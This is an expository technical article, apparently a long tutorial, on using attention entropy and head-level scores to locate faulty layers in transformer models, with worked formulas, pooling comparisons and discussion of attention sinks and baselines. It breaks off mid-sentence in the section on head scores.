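# Using attention entropy and head-level attention scores to locate faulty layers in transformer models

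## How attention works and what counts as a faulty layer

Attention entropy and head-level attention scores are both calculated from the attention weights of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many models that process images. These weights set how much each word, or each patch of an image, contributes to the processing of another, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record them while it runs. Entropy is a single number for how widely a set of weights is spread, and a head score is a number for where the weight of one attention unit, or head, falls. Several research groups have proposed using such numbers to find the part of a network responsible for an error, such as a caption that names an object missing from the picture, a training run that fails, or a programming mistake in the attention code.

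Using attention weights to locate faulty layers is attractive because the model already computes them. Whether it works depends on what it means for a layer to be "responsible" for a fault, which papers often define loosely.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Models that take images as input also turn patches of the picture into tokens. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which was built for translation and had two stacks of six layers each. OpenAI's GPT-3 has a single stack of 96. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

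Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. For the token at position $i$ in layer $l$, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it at any depth as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and the paper reports hints that some heads and neurons do this. Attention heads many layers later can also retrieve information that an earlier layer stored at a different token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses this property to explain how models keep track of what characters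 in a story believe. A mistake can therefore enter the stream at one layer and token and become visible at a different layer and token.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum and this last step is linear, the logit for the word "table" is also a sum, with one term for the initial vector and one for each attention head and feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this decomposition to measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction. A component can also affect the prediction indirectly, by changing what later components receive, but its own term doesn't include that effect.

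### One attention head, step by step

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. The standard version of BERT, an early transformer that learned by filling in hidden words, has twelve layers with twelve heads each, for a total of 144.

1. It multiplies the vectors in the residual stream by three learned matrices. This gives the current token a query, and gives every token a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only to compute the weights; values carry the content that the head will move.
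2. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with each key. A larger product means a closer match.
3. It divides each product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If their components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the next steps with gradients too small to learn from. Their heads had $d_k = 64$, so they divided by 8.
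4. It adds a mask: 0 for each token it may use and minus infinity for each token it may not. In a model that writes from left to right, the mask rules out all later tokens.
5. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. The results are non-negative and sum to 1, and a score of minus infinity becomes exactly 0. These are the attention weights.
6. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products.
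7. It multiplies that sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

Steps 2 to 6, for all tokens at once, fit in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, and $M$ is the mask. The softmax term is a table of weights, usually written $A$, whose row $i$ holds the weights for token $i$. Attention entropy and the attention-based head scores use only $A$ from the formula.

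Elhage and colleagues show that a head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it takes information from, while its value and output matrices determine what it takes and what it writes, and that the two are completely separable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides the head in the same way. A diagnostic that uses only the attention weights $A$ therefore covers only the query and key half. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a weight of 0.6 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

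A head can attend heavily to a token that has little influence on the model's output. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (*What Does BERT Look At?*, 2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments and found that in layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP], the token that separates stretches of text. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token segment, each [SEP] would get about 1/128 of it. Yet from layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small, which means that attending more or less to it would hardly have changed BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function does not apply.

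### The entropy of a row of weights

Since each row of $A$ is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, it has a Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, define it for row $i$ as

$$H(A_i) = -\sum_{j} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

where a weight of 0 contributes nothing. If all the weight sits on one token, the entropy is 0. If $n$ tokens share it equally, the entropy is $\log n$, the highest value that $n$ tokens allow. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Over four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give 1.39 nats, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94, and a single weight of 1 gives 0.

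An entropy is easier to interpret when converted to a number of tokens. Clark and colleagues measured an average attention entropy of 3.89 nats for the start-of-text marker in BERT's last layer. Attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens would have the same entropy, and their segments had at most 128 tokens.

The maximum entropy, $\log n$, rises with the number of available tokens. Under a left-to-right mask, the tenth token can reach at most 2.30 nats and the hundredth 4.61, so a later token may show higher entropy only because it has more tokens to attend to. Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens receive the weight. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the right part of an image can have the same entropy as one that puts 0.9 on the wrong part. It is therefore useful to measure attention mass as well, which is the total weight a head gives to a chosen set of tokens, such as those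 of the image. Each layer has a separate entropy value for each head at each token, and researchers pool these values in different ways to get a single entropy for the layer.

### Three things that go by the name of fault

Software engineers use "fault" for a defect in the code or the weights. *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) collected 555 real faults from 96 projects and classed 292 of them as specific to attention. Many of these are in a recognisable part of the formula. The mask accounted for 25% of the 292, the projections to queries, keys and values and the splitting into heads for 21.9%, and the computation of the scores for 13%. Some developers had left out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Others had applied the mask after the softmax instead of before it; if the code then zeroes the forbidden weights, the remaining ones no longer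 sum to 1.

Most of these defects need no subtle diagnostic, since 63.8% of the attention-specific faults produced a crash or some other immediate error. Such a diagnostic is more useful for the 21.9% that silently corrupted or degraded the model's work and the 14.2% that surfaced only after long use or in rare conditions. In one silent case, a BERT model reused stored keys and values but failed to update the relative positions of new tokens, so it computed wrong attention weights without any warning.

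A defect of this kind has a location that someone can look up. Jahan and colleagues read the root causes from the bug fixes, and an experimenter who corrupts a layer's weights on purpose knows which layer it was. Even so, the location may be a line of code and not a layer: if every layer calls the same broken mask function, no single layer is the faulty one. (One caution about terms. Jahan and colleagues' rule for detecting mask faults describes uniform attention as "low entropy". By the definition above, uniform attention has the highest entropy there is.)

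For researchers who train models, a fault is instead a breakdown of training, in which the loss (the error that training is supposed to reduce) swings wildly or diverges. Zhai and colleagues found that attention entropy often drops towards zero at the same time, and named the drop entropy collapse. When they doubled the default learning rate of a well-tuned image model, its attention entropy collapsed and training diverged. One can check which layer's entropy fell first, but this would not identify a defective part, because the trigger was the learning rate, which applied to the whole network.

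In research on hallucination, a "faulty layer" is usually a component of a sound model that contributes to a particular wrong output. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase this way. The code runs as written, and the weights that produce one bad caption also produce good ones. Calling a layer faulty is therefore a claim about what the model would have written if that layer had behaved differently. Several layers might each be able to change the output, or no single one might, and there is no ground truth for which layer is at fault.

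When the fault is a defect in code or weights, a researcher can measure how often the diagnostic identifies the correct location. When training breaks down or a sound model gives a wrong output, there is no known correct location for comparison, so evidence for any location has to come from experiments that change the network.

### From a measurement to a cause

A complete diagnosis takes four steps. The researcher measures a quantity such as each layer's entropy, compares it with a reference, and flags whatever differs by more than some margin. The last step, which many studies skip, is to intervene on the flagged component, for instance by removing it or copying in its activity from another run, to see whether the error goes away.

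The comparison matters because healthy networks vary a great deal. Some healthy heads in BERT, especially in the lower layers, typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention weight. In image models, the normal pattern depends on the training method. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) compared three pre-trained models of the same design.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* compares attention heads in three image models. The model trained on labelled pictures had some sharply focused heads in its lower layers and mostly broad ones in its higher layers, and the model trained by contrasting images was similar. The model trained to reconstruct hidden patches had both focused and broad heads in every layer. A threshold tuned on one of these models could therefore flag good layers in another. A layer's attention could instead be compared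 with a clean run of the same model, with the model's other layers, or with the same layer's attention on outputs known to be correct.

A diagnosis can support three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Detection means establishing that an output or a model is wrong, which requires only a measure that differs between wrong and right cases. Localisation means identifying the layer, head or other component where the error arises, and the direct test uses errors whose location the researcher already knows. Causation means that the identified component produced the error, and showing this requires an intervention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, similarly treats claims about circuits (sets of components that jointly produce a behaviour) as causal because they assert that certain components mediate the output.

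Suppose a model describes a photograph of four chairs on a rug as "chairs around a dining table". As it produces the word "table", layer 20's attention to the image spreads widely, and its entropy is well above normal. Layer 20 may have failed to gather the visual evidence that would have ruled out a table. Alternatively, layer 8 may have already added a strong signal for "table" to the residual stream, and layer 20 has high entropy because the picture contains no table for its heads to attend to. Or a feed-forward block may have supplied the word, with little influence from attention, because chairs and tables so often occur together in the training data. The entropy could be the same in all three cases, and equally useful as a warning that the word is wrong, but the error arose in layer 20 only in the first case.

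Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with a spurious "dining table", and write that their entropy measure "pinpoints faulty layers". They tested the measure directly on captions that MiniGPT-4, a model that reads images, wrote for 500 photographs. Entropy was significantly higher at hallucinated object words than at real ones (p < 0.001). This is evidence that entropy can detect hallucinated words, but not that it can locate faulty layers, because the test included no layer already known to be faulty. They also adjusted heads in the flagged layers and got fewer hallucinations. That result bears on causation, but the adjustment could have compensated for a fault in another layer. For example, stronger attention to the image in layer 20 might outweigh a mistake made in layer 8.

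## Measuring the entropy of a layer and deciding that it is abnormal

A layer with 32 heads that processes 1,000 tokens produces 32 tables of attention weights with 1,000 rows each, and each row has its own entropy. To flag the layer, a researcher must combine these 32,000 entropies into one number and decide what value is normal. Neither step has a standard method. Two reasonable ways of combining the heads can give opposite results for which of two layers is more diffuse, and entropy can differ by as much as three nats between layers of a healthy model.

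### Choosing the rows and the kind of entropy

Zhai and colleagues monitored training, so they averaged over everything: all heads, all examples, and all $T$ rows of each table.

$$\text{Ent}(A) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(A_i)$$

This average is too coarse to detect a single wrong word. If one row in 1,000 shifts by 3 nats, the average moves by only 0.003 nats. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, use only the last token's row, on the grounds that the last token gathers information from the whole preceding text. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) uses only the row for the word the model is generating. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) averages over positions and heads and then sums over layers, so the result describes the whole model and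 can't be used to locate a fault within it.

Most of this work uses Shannon entropy, but other measures of spread exist. Rényi-2 entropy squares the weights before adding them:

$$H_2(a) = -\log \sum_j a_j^2$$

Rényi-2 entropy has the same minimum and maximum as Shannon entropy, but it is lower when the nonzero weights are unequal, because it squares the weights and so gives the large ones more influence. The two measures can rank a pair of rows in opposite orders. Suppose one row puts 0.7 on one token and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over 100 others, while a second row divides its weight equally among five tokens. Shannon entropy is 1.99 for the first row and 1.61 for the second, while Rényi-2 entropy is 0.71 for the first and 1.61 for the second. Shannon entropy is therefore better for detecting a faint, wide scatter of attention, and Rényi-2 entropy is better for detecting whether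 a few tokens dominate.

Many researchers also divide by the highest value that $n$ tokens allow:

$$\tilde{H}(a) = \frac{H(a)}{\log n}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Chen, Chen and colleagues use this scaling to remove the effect of text length, but it removes only part of it, as explained below.

### Combining the heads

Suppose a layer has $R$ heads, and head $h$ gives token $j$ the weight $a_{h,j}$. There are three common ways to compute a single entropy for the layer from these weights.

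The mean of the head entropies treats each head separately and averages at the end:

$$H_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{h=1}^{R} H(a_h)$$

The entropy of the averaged weights merges the heads before measuring anything:

$$H_{\text{avg}} = H(\bar{a}), \qquad \bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{h=1}^{R} a_{h,j}$$

The entropy of the maximum keeps, for each token, the largest weight that any head gives it, and rescales these maxima to sum to 1:

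$$H_{\text{max}} = H(q), \qquad q_j = \frac{\max_h a_{h,j}}{\sum_k \max_h a_{h,k}}$$

Chen, Chen and colleagues take the mean of the (normalised) head entropies. *Correcting Visual Blur* and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) average the attention weights across heads before computing the entropy. Yang and colleagues use the maximum in their Layer Image Attention Entropy.

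A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two layers each have two heads attending to four tokens. In layer X, one head puts all its weight on token 1 and the other puts all its weight on token 2. In layer Y, both heads put 0.9 on token 1 and split the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three tokens.

| How the heads are combined | X, Shannon | Y, Shannon | X, Rényi-2 | Y, Rényi-2 |
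|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of head entropies | 0 | 0.435 | 0 | 0.207 |
| Entropy of averaged weights | 0.693 | 0.435 | 0.693 | 0.207 |
| Entropy of the maximum | 0.693 | 0.435 | 0.693 | 0.207 |

For layer X, the averaged weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The maxima are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which rescale to the same weights, so both methods give an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Layer Y's heads are identical, so merging them doesn't change the entropy. Y is therefore more diffuse than X by the mean of the head entropies, but less diffuse by the other two methods. The ranking still reverses with Rényi-2 entropy or after dividing by $\log 4$.

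The reversal happens because averaging the heads' weights before computing entropy adds the differences between heads to the result. This pooled entropy is never lower than the mean of the head entropies, and the two are equal only when all heads have the same weights. The gap can be as large as $\log R$ for $R$ heads, or 3.47 nats for 32 heads. For example, if each of a layer's 32 heads attends to exactly one token, and each to a different one, the mean head entropy is 0 and the pooled entropy is 3.47 nats.

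Taking the maximum also lets a single head change the result a great deal. If 31 of 32 heads put all their weight on token 1 and one head puts all its weight on token 2, the averaged weights have an entropy of only 0.14, but the maximum still gives 0.693, as if the heads were evenly divided. This sensitivity is useful for Yang and colleagues' purpose, which is to quantify whether a layer contains heads with overly diffuse focus. But layer X contains no diffuse head and still gets the higher score. In a picture with several objects, a layer with one sharply focused head per object would get a high score for the same reason.

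All three methods are valid. The mean of the head entropies measures how focused the typical head is, and the pooled versions measure how much of the input the layer covers. High pooled entropy alone does not show that any head in the layer lost focus. Checking for this takes little extra compute, since the separate head entropies are available from the same run. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection* runs a related check by varying which heads it includes in the average.

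### Length and the causal mask

Attention entropy over $n$ tokens is at most $\log n$, so raw entropies are not directly comparable between texts of different lengths or between attention blocks that draw on different numbers of tokens. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares designs whose attention covers the whole prompt with an encoder-decoder design whose relevant attention covers only one region of the test input, and notes that their maximum entropies differ for this reason. The maximum can also differ between layers of one network if some can attend only to a window of recent tokens while others can attend to the full text.

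Dividing by $\log n$ corrects the comparison fully only for heads that spread their attention over everything. Consider a head that always divides its weight equally among the five most recent tokens. Its raw entropy is 1.61 nats in a text of any length. Its normalised entropy is 0.70 when there are 10 tokens and 0.23 when there are 1,000, so the head seems to become more focused although its behaviour hasn't changed. For a head that attends evenly to all available tokens, the raw entropy rises from 2.30 to 6.91 over the same range and the normalised one stays at 1. Real layers contain both kinds of head. The safest comparison is between texts of similar length, at similar positions. (Within a single run, where every layer attends to the same $n$ tokens, the division changes no ranking and does no harm.)

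Under a left-to-right mask, the maximum possible entropy also rises from row to row, so the average over all rows has a lower maximum than the last row. For 100 tokens the maximum is 3.64 nats for the average and 4.61 for the last row, and for 1,000 tokens it is 5.91 and 6.91. Two studies of the same perfectly diffuse head will therefore differ by up to about one nat if one reports the average over rows and the other reports the last row.

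Length may also explain part of a published trend. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) tracked attention entropy as models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found that it rose in every model. The reported layer entropies go well above 1, so they can't have been divided by $\log n$. Each generated token adds one more token to attend to, and that alone would raise the entropy somewhat.

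### Attention sinks

The [SEP] token that absorbed over half of all attention in BERT's middle layers is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is often the first token. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, trained a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters and found that it attended more to special tokens and punctuation than to any other type of token. They also cite earlier work showing that deeper layers attend more to the initial tokens than lower layers do, and that models perform worse when those tokens are removed from memory. A sink is thus a normal part of a working model, and its strength changes with depth.

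It also has a large effect on entropy. If a head gives the sink a share $s$ of its weight, and the weights on all the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, are $a'$, then

$$H(a) = \underbrace{-s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)}_{\text{the split between sink and rest}} + (1-s)\,H(a')$$

Suppose there are 100 tokens, and a head puts a share $s$ of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99. With $s = 0.5$ the entropy is 2.99 nats, and with $s = 0.9$ it is 0.78. Attention over the meaningful tokens is as diffuse as possible in both cases, but someone who saw only the 0.78 would probably call the head focused. Chen, Chen and colleagues found this in practice in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, where most of the heads with consistently low entropy across 11 tasks behaved as sinks.

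One remedy is to drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) hid BERT's special tokens and renormalised the other weights to see subtler patterns. In the example above, this would give 4.60 nats for both heads. But the sink's share, $s$, may itself be informative. If heads attend to the sink when no other token is relevant to them, as Clark and colleagues suspected for [SEP], then a diagnostic should record a rise in $s$. Reporting $s$ alongside $H(a')$ keeps that information.

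Sinks can distort other attention measurements too. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) measured how attention declines with the distance between tokens. In two of its three models, attention jumped at a distance of exactly 100 tokens, to 267% and 157% above its level at a distance of 5. The jump was an artifact of how the study sampled its texts, which made the token 100 places back the first token in the text, and therefore the sink.

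### Keeping only some of the tokens

Researchers who study image descriptions usually want the entropy over image tokens alone. The weights on those tokens sum to some attention mass $m$ below 1, so they no longer form a distribution. If someone applies the entropy formula to them anyway, without rescaling, the result is

$$-\sum_{j} a_j \log a_j = m\,H(p) - m\log m, \qquad p_j = \frac{a_j}{m}$$

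which mixes the spread over the image, $H(p)$, with the amount of attention the image gets, $m$. Take two heads that both spread their image attention evenly over 576 image tokens, one with a mass of 0.5 and the other with a mass of 0.1. The formula gives 3.52 and 0.87. The head that almost ignores the image would seem to be the more sharply focused one.

Dividing each weight by $m$ solves this, and both heads then have an entropy of $\log 576 = 6.356$. However, a head with 0.1% of its attention on the image then counts as much as one with 90%. *Correcting Visual Blur* therefore measures the attention mass on the image separately.

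Applying the softmax function a second time is a more damaging way to make the weights sum to 1. The mistake is easy to make because softmax is the standard way to turn scores into a distribution, but attention weights are already the output of a softmax. They lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.718, and after a second softmax no token can have more than 2.718 times the weight of any other. With 576 tokens, the resulting distribution is nearly flat whatever the original pattern was.

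Suppose the image tokens hold half of the attention.

| How the image weights are rescaled | Spread evenly over 576 tokens | All on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by their sum | 6.356 | 0 |
| Applying softmax again | 6.3561 | 6.3558 |

The most diffuse pattern possible and the most concentrated one now differ by 0.0003 nats. Even if the single token had all of the model's attention instead of half, the value would fall only to 6.354. The order is still correct, so a rank-based test could still report a significant difference between two groups of words, but rounding can erase even the order. Models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, and the common half-precision format can't represent steps smaller than about 0.004 at this size. If the code stores the entropies in that format, the two values become the same number. Yang and colleagues write the rescaling step in their formula as $P(\cdot)$,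 which could mean either operation. Anyone who reimplements such a measure should test it on an even pattern and a one-token pattern before trusting it.

### How entropy varies with depth in working models

*Attention Degradation* measured attention entropy at each layer of three language models and found a different pattern in each. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, entropy fell steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23. LLaMA-1B had a W-shaped profile, with a minimum of 0.91 at layer 3, a peak of 2.25 at layer 8 and another low of 1.02 at layer 14. In GPT-2, entropy rose and fell across the layers, and attention in the last layer was fairly diffuse (2.32 nats at layer 12).

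The study interprets OPT's decline in entropy as gradual refinement, in which attention narrows step by step. That may be right, but an attention sink can also produce low entropy. A head with 90% of its weight on a sink and the rest spread evenly over 99 tokens has an entropy of 0.78, almost exactly what OPT-1.3B reached at layer 23. Entropy alone can't distinguish a layer that focuses on the relevant word from one that attends mostly to the first token.

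The shape for LLaMA seems repeatable. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics* also measured a small LLaMA model, using different questions, and found its lowest entropies (1.015 to 1.378) in layers 2, 3, 13, 14 and 16 and its highest (2.321 to 2.787) in layer 1 and several of layers 7 to 10. Both studies therefore found low entropy near layers 3 and 14 and high entropy near layer 8. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe a universal progression through three phases in the open models they examined, with very similar head patterns in models of different sizes that share the same number of layers and heads. "Universal" is hard to reconcile with OPT's steady fall and GPT-2's oscillation. Still, the similarity between models of the same layout suggests that much of a layer's entropy comes from the architecture rather than from any particular input.

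Layers with very low attention entropy also occur in models that perform well. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained image classifiers of four sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The ordinary versions classified between 93.3% and 96.3% of the pictures correctly, though some of their layers had low entropy. Masumura and Taki then trained versions that pass attention scores from each layer to the next. These also had low-entropy layers, and the paper concludes that the modification does not work by preventing entropy collapse. Because the modification hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, these results don't show what happens to entropy when a model improves a lot.

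In some layers, concentrated attention seems to be useful. Ballout and colleagues trained BERT on nested arithmetic problems and found that the tokens receiving the most attention in layer 10 tended to be the answers to the sub-problems, much as a person would simplify the inner brackets first. When they froze most of BERT and trained only one layer (along with some small rescaling parameters), layer 10 gave better results than layer 12, the final layer. A rule that treated concentrated attention as a symptom might have flagged layer 10 as faulty, even though it was the better one to train.

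High entropy is no better as a general sign of a faulty layer. Chen, Chen and colleagues switched off groups of heads in Qwen3-0.6B and found that performance fell most when they removed the high-entropy ones. These heads attended selectively to tokens scattered across the whole text, including the evidence needed for an answer, rather than spreading their weight uniformly. The team designed a training method that runs high-entropy heads several times. At 573 million parameters, its best version raised the average benchmark score from 35.4% to 36.4%, and at 1.2 billion parameters the gain was at most 0.3 points. These gains are modest, but the method assumes that high-entropy heads are useful, which conflicts with diagnostics that treat a high-entropy layer as faulty.

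Kobyzev and colleagues compared four whole models, each with 125 million parameters and a different attention mechanism. The standard model had the lowest entropy and averaged 39.8% on eight benchmarks. The two with the highest entropy averaged 40.3% and 40.5%, and the one in between averaged 41.2%. These gaps are small and the mechanisms differ in more than entropy, but if there is a best level of entropy, the results suggest it lies between the extremes.

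### What to compare a layer with

Normal entropy depends on the model, the depth, the position and the text, so a fixed threshold such as "above 2 nats" means little by itself. It would flag layer 8 of LLaMA-1B on ordinary text but miss a doubling of entropy in layer 23 of OPT-1.3B. The alternative is to compare the layer's entropy with one of four kinds of reference.

One can compare a layer's entropy with that of other layers in the same run. This needs no labels, second model or extra computation, so it can be done while the model is generating. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection* uses this comparison to choose a layer for contrastive decoding, which picks the next word by contrasting the predictions of different layers. One version chooses the candidate layer with the highest entropy, on the hypothesis that broad attention is a useful cue. Another chooses the layer with the lowest, on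 the hypothesis that narrow attention reflects reliance on specific evidence. Both versions always return a layer, because some layer always has the highest or lowest entropy. This is fine for choosing a layer, but in diagnosis it means that the method will flag a "worst" layer even in a healthy run.

Yang and colleagues compare each layer with the lowest entropy among the layers before it. They don't use the final layer, the more usual baseline, because they correct attention during the run, before the final layer has run. Applied without a margin to the text-only depth profiles above, their rule would flag every layer after the third in LLaMA-1B, where entropy never again falls below 0.91, and no layer from 1 to 23 in OPT-1.3B, where each layer sets a new minimum. Neither result would indicate whether a layer is faulty. Their measure covers only image tokens, so its profile may be flatter,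 but someone would have to check that on correct captions first. Comparison within a run also can't detect a defect that affects all layers equally, such as a broken mask function that every layer calls.

One baseline is the same layer's attention entropy on correct outputs. A researcher measures layer 20, for example, on both correct and wrong outputs, and flags it only if its entropy differs between the two groups. Comparing a layer with itself removes the effect of depth on normal entropy levels.

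Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this design to study safety in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*. They gave image-reading models 2,676 harmful requests whose intent becomes clear only from several pictures together, and used a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. In four of the models, they compared the head-averaged entropy of safe and unsafe answers for every layer and every segment of the answer. Unsafe answers had lower entropy on average. The gap extended across many layers in the two ordinary chat models, and was concentrated in the early segments in the two models that reason at length before answering. Single-image requests showed no clear pattern. Safe and unsafe answers had similar average lengths, which rules out answer length, the most obvious confound. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational.

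The bad outputs here had lower entropy than the good ones, whereas Yang and colleagues found higher entropy at hallucinated words. There is no general rule about whether higher or lower entropy indicates a problem, so the reference has to come from the same kind of task.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, one of the chat models with the clear gap, Chen, Lu and colleagues found that only 0.7% of the safe answers, which make up the "correct" group, were refusals that correctly explained the harm. About 72% were evasive answers with harmless but unhelpful content, and 23% came from misunderstanding the request. The entropy gap may therefore reflect whether an answer engages with the puzzle or stays vague, and only indirectly whether it is safe. The researchers suggest instead that models concentrate on solving the task and neglect the safety constraints, and the heatmaps are consistent with both explanations.

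Even with well-matched groups, a difference at layer 20 may only be carried over from an earlier layer. Testing many layers also produces false positives. With 32 layers and a 5% significance level, one or two layers would be flagged on average even if there were no real difference.

**A clean copy of the model.** If someone suspects that a model's weights have been corrupted, and an intact copy exists, they can run the same text through both. Of the four comparisons, only this one can locate the damage almost by logic alone, because the two runs are identical until they reach the first altered component. If the damage is in a layer's query or key matrices, the attention weights first differ in that layer. If it is in the value or output matrices or in the feed-forward block, they first differ one layer later. The earliest difference therefore matters most, and the largest may be many layers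 later. Comparing attention weights is better than comparing their entropies, since damage that moves all of a head's attention from one token to another leaves its entropy at 0.

The logic fails when the two copies differ everywhere, as they do after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention changed in each layer of fine-tuned models. It also scored each layer with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection inside the network contributes to the output. To compare the two sets of scores, it converted each set into shares of its total and calculated the entropy of those shares, divided by the logarithm of the number of layers. This entropy is over layers, not tokens. A value near 1 means all layers have similar scores,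 and a value near 0 means a few layers have nearly all of the total.

In every model and task, the attention changes were spread much more evenly over the layers than the importance scores. Most of the layers whose attention had changed therefore contributed little to the behaviour. Comparing a model with the original would flag many layers, and the size of the change would be a poor guide to which ones matter. An earlier checkpoint of the same training run is a similarly weak reference. When Chen, Chen and colleagues trained a 573-million-parameter model from scratch, head entropies generally drifted downwards throughout the run, and deep layers changed on a different schedule from shallow ones.

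When an uncorrupted model hallucinates, there is no clean copy to compare it with, because its weights are already the clean ones. The closest substitute is the same model run on a slightly altered input that it handles correctly.

**A learned classifier.** Instead of choosing a threshold for each layer, a researcher can train a small model on labelled examples to predict errors from all the layer entropies at once. In the simplest case this is a logistic regression:

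$$P(\text{error}) = \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_{l} w_l H_l\right)$$

where $H_l$ is the entropy of layer $l$, $b$ and the $w_l$ are numbers learned from the examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a probability. The classifier learns each layer's usual level and direction from the data, so it can cope with a model in which errors go with high entropy at layer 8 and low entropy at layer 20. It can also pick up a combination of small shifts that no single-layer threshold would catch. For detection it is often the strongest option.

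The largest $w_l$ does not reliably identify the faulty layer, because all layers write to the same residual stream and their entropies tend to rise and fall together. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a regression can give the weight to either one or divide it between them. Retraining on a different sample may therefore move the largest weight from layer 19 to layer 21 with no loss of accuracy. The classifier will also use any shortcut in its training examples. If the wrong answers in the training set are longer than the right ones, raw entropy will predict errors just because its maximum, $\log n$, grows with length, and accuracy will fall on a set where the lengths match.

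## Scoring individual attention heads

An entropy score or classifier applied to whole layers can at best locate a faulty layer, and the 32 heads in that layer may behave quite differently. People debugging a model often want more detail. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (*AttentionViz*, 2023) interviewed five machine-learning researchers before designing a tool for viewing attention patterns, four of whom wanted to look for irregularities that could help with debugging.

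Attention mass, peak weight and entropy use only the attention weights and measure where a head attends. Scores based on vector length, projection, gradients or ablation also account for what the head adds to the residual stream. Different scores can rank the same heads in very different orders.

### Scores from the attention weights alone

For one query token, let $a_j$ be the weight that a head gives to token $j$. The attention mass on a region $R$, such as the image tokens, and the peak weight are

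$$m_R = \sum_{j \in R} a_j, \qquad a_{\text{peak}} = \max_j a_j$$

and the entropy is $H(a)$, as before. A single run of the model supplies all three for every head. The main cost is memory: the full tables for 1,000 tokens and 1,024 heads contain about a billion weights, and the fastest attention code never stores them. Recording only the current token's row brings this down to about a million.

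The usefulness of attention mass depends on the choice of region. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), attention weights can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input, provided someone knows which part is right. For a question about a passage, a person can usually mark the sentence that holds the answer. When a model hallucinates a table in a picture, there is no right region to mark, because no part of the picture shows a table. The obvious substitute is the attention mass on the whole image.

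Peak weight can be computed without specifying a region of the input, but a head that puts 0.95 of its weight on an attention sink will score higher than one that puts 0.6 on the evidence. Sinks also distort entropy, because concentrating attention on a sink lowers a head's entropy and makes the head appear focused on relevant tokens.

### Scores that include what the head writes

With value vector $v_j$ and output matrix $W_O$, token $j$'s contribution to the residual stream through a head is $a_j W_O v_j$. One score is the length of that vector:

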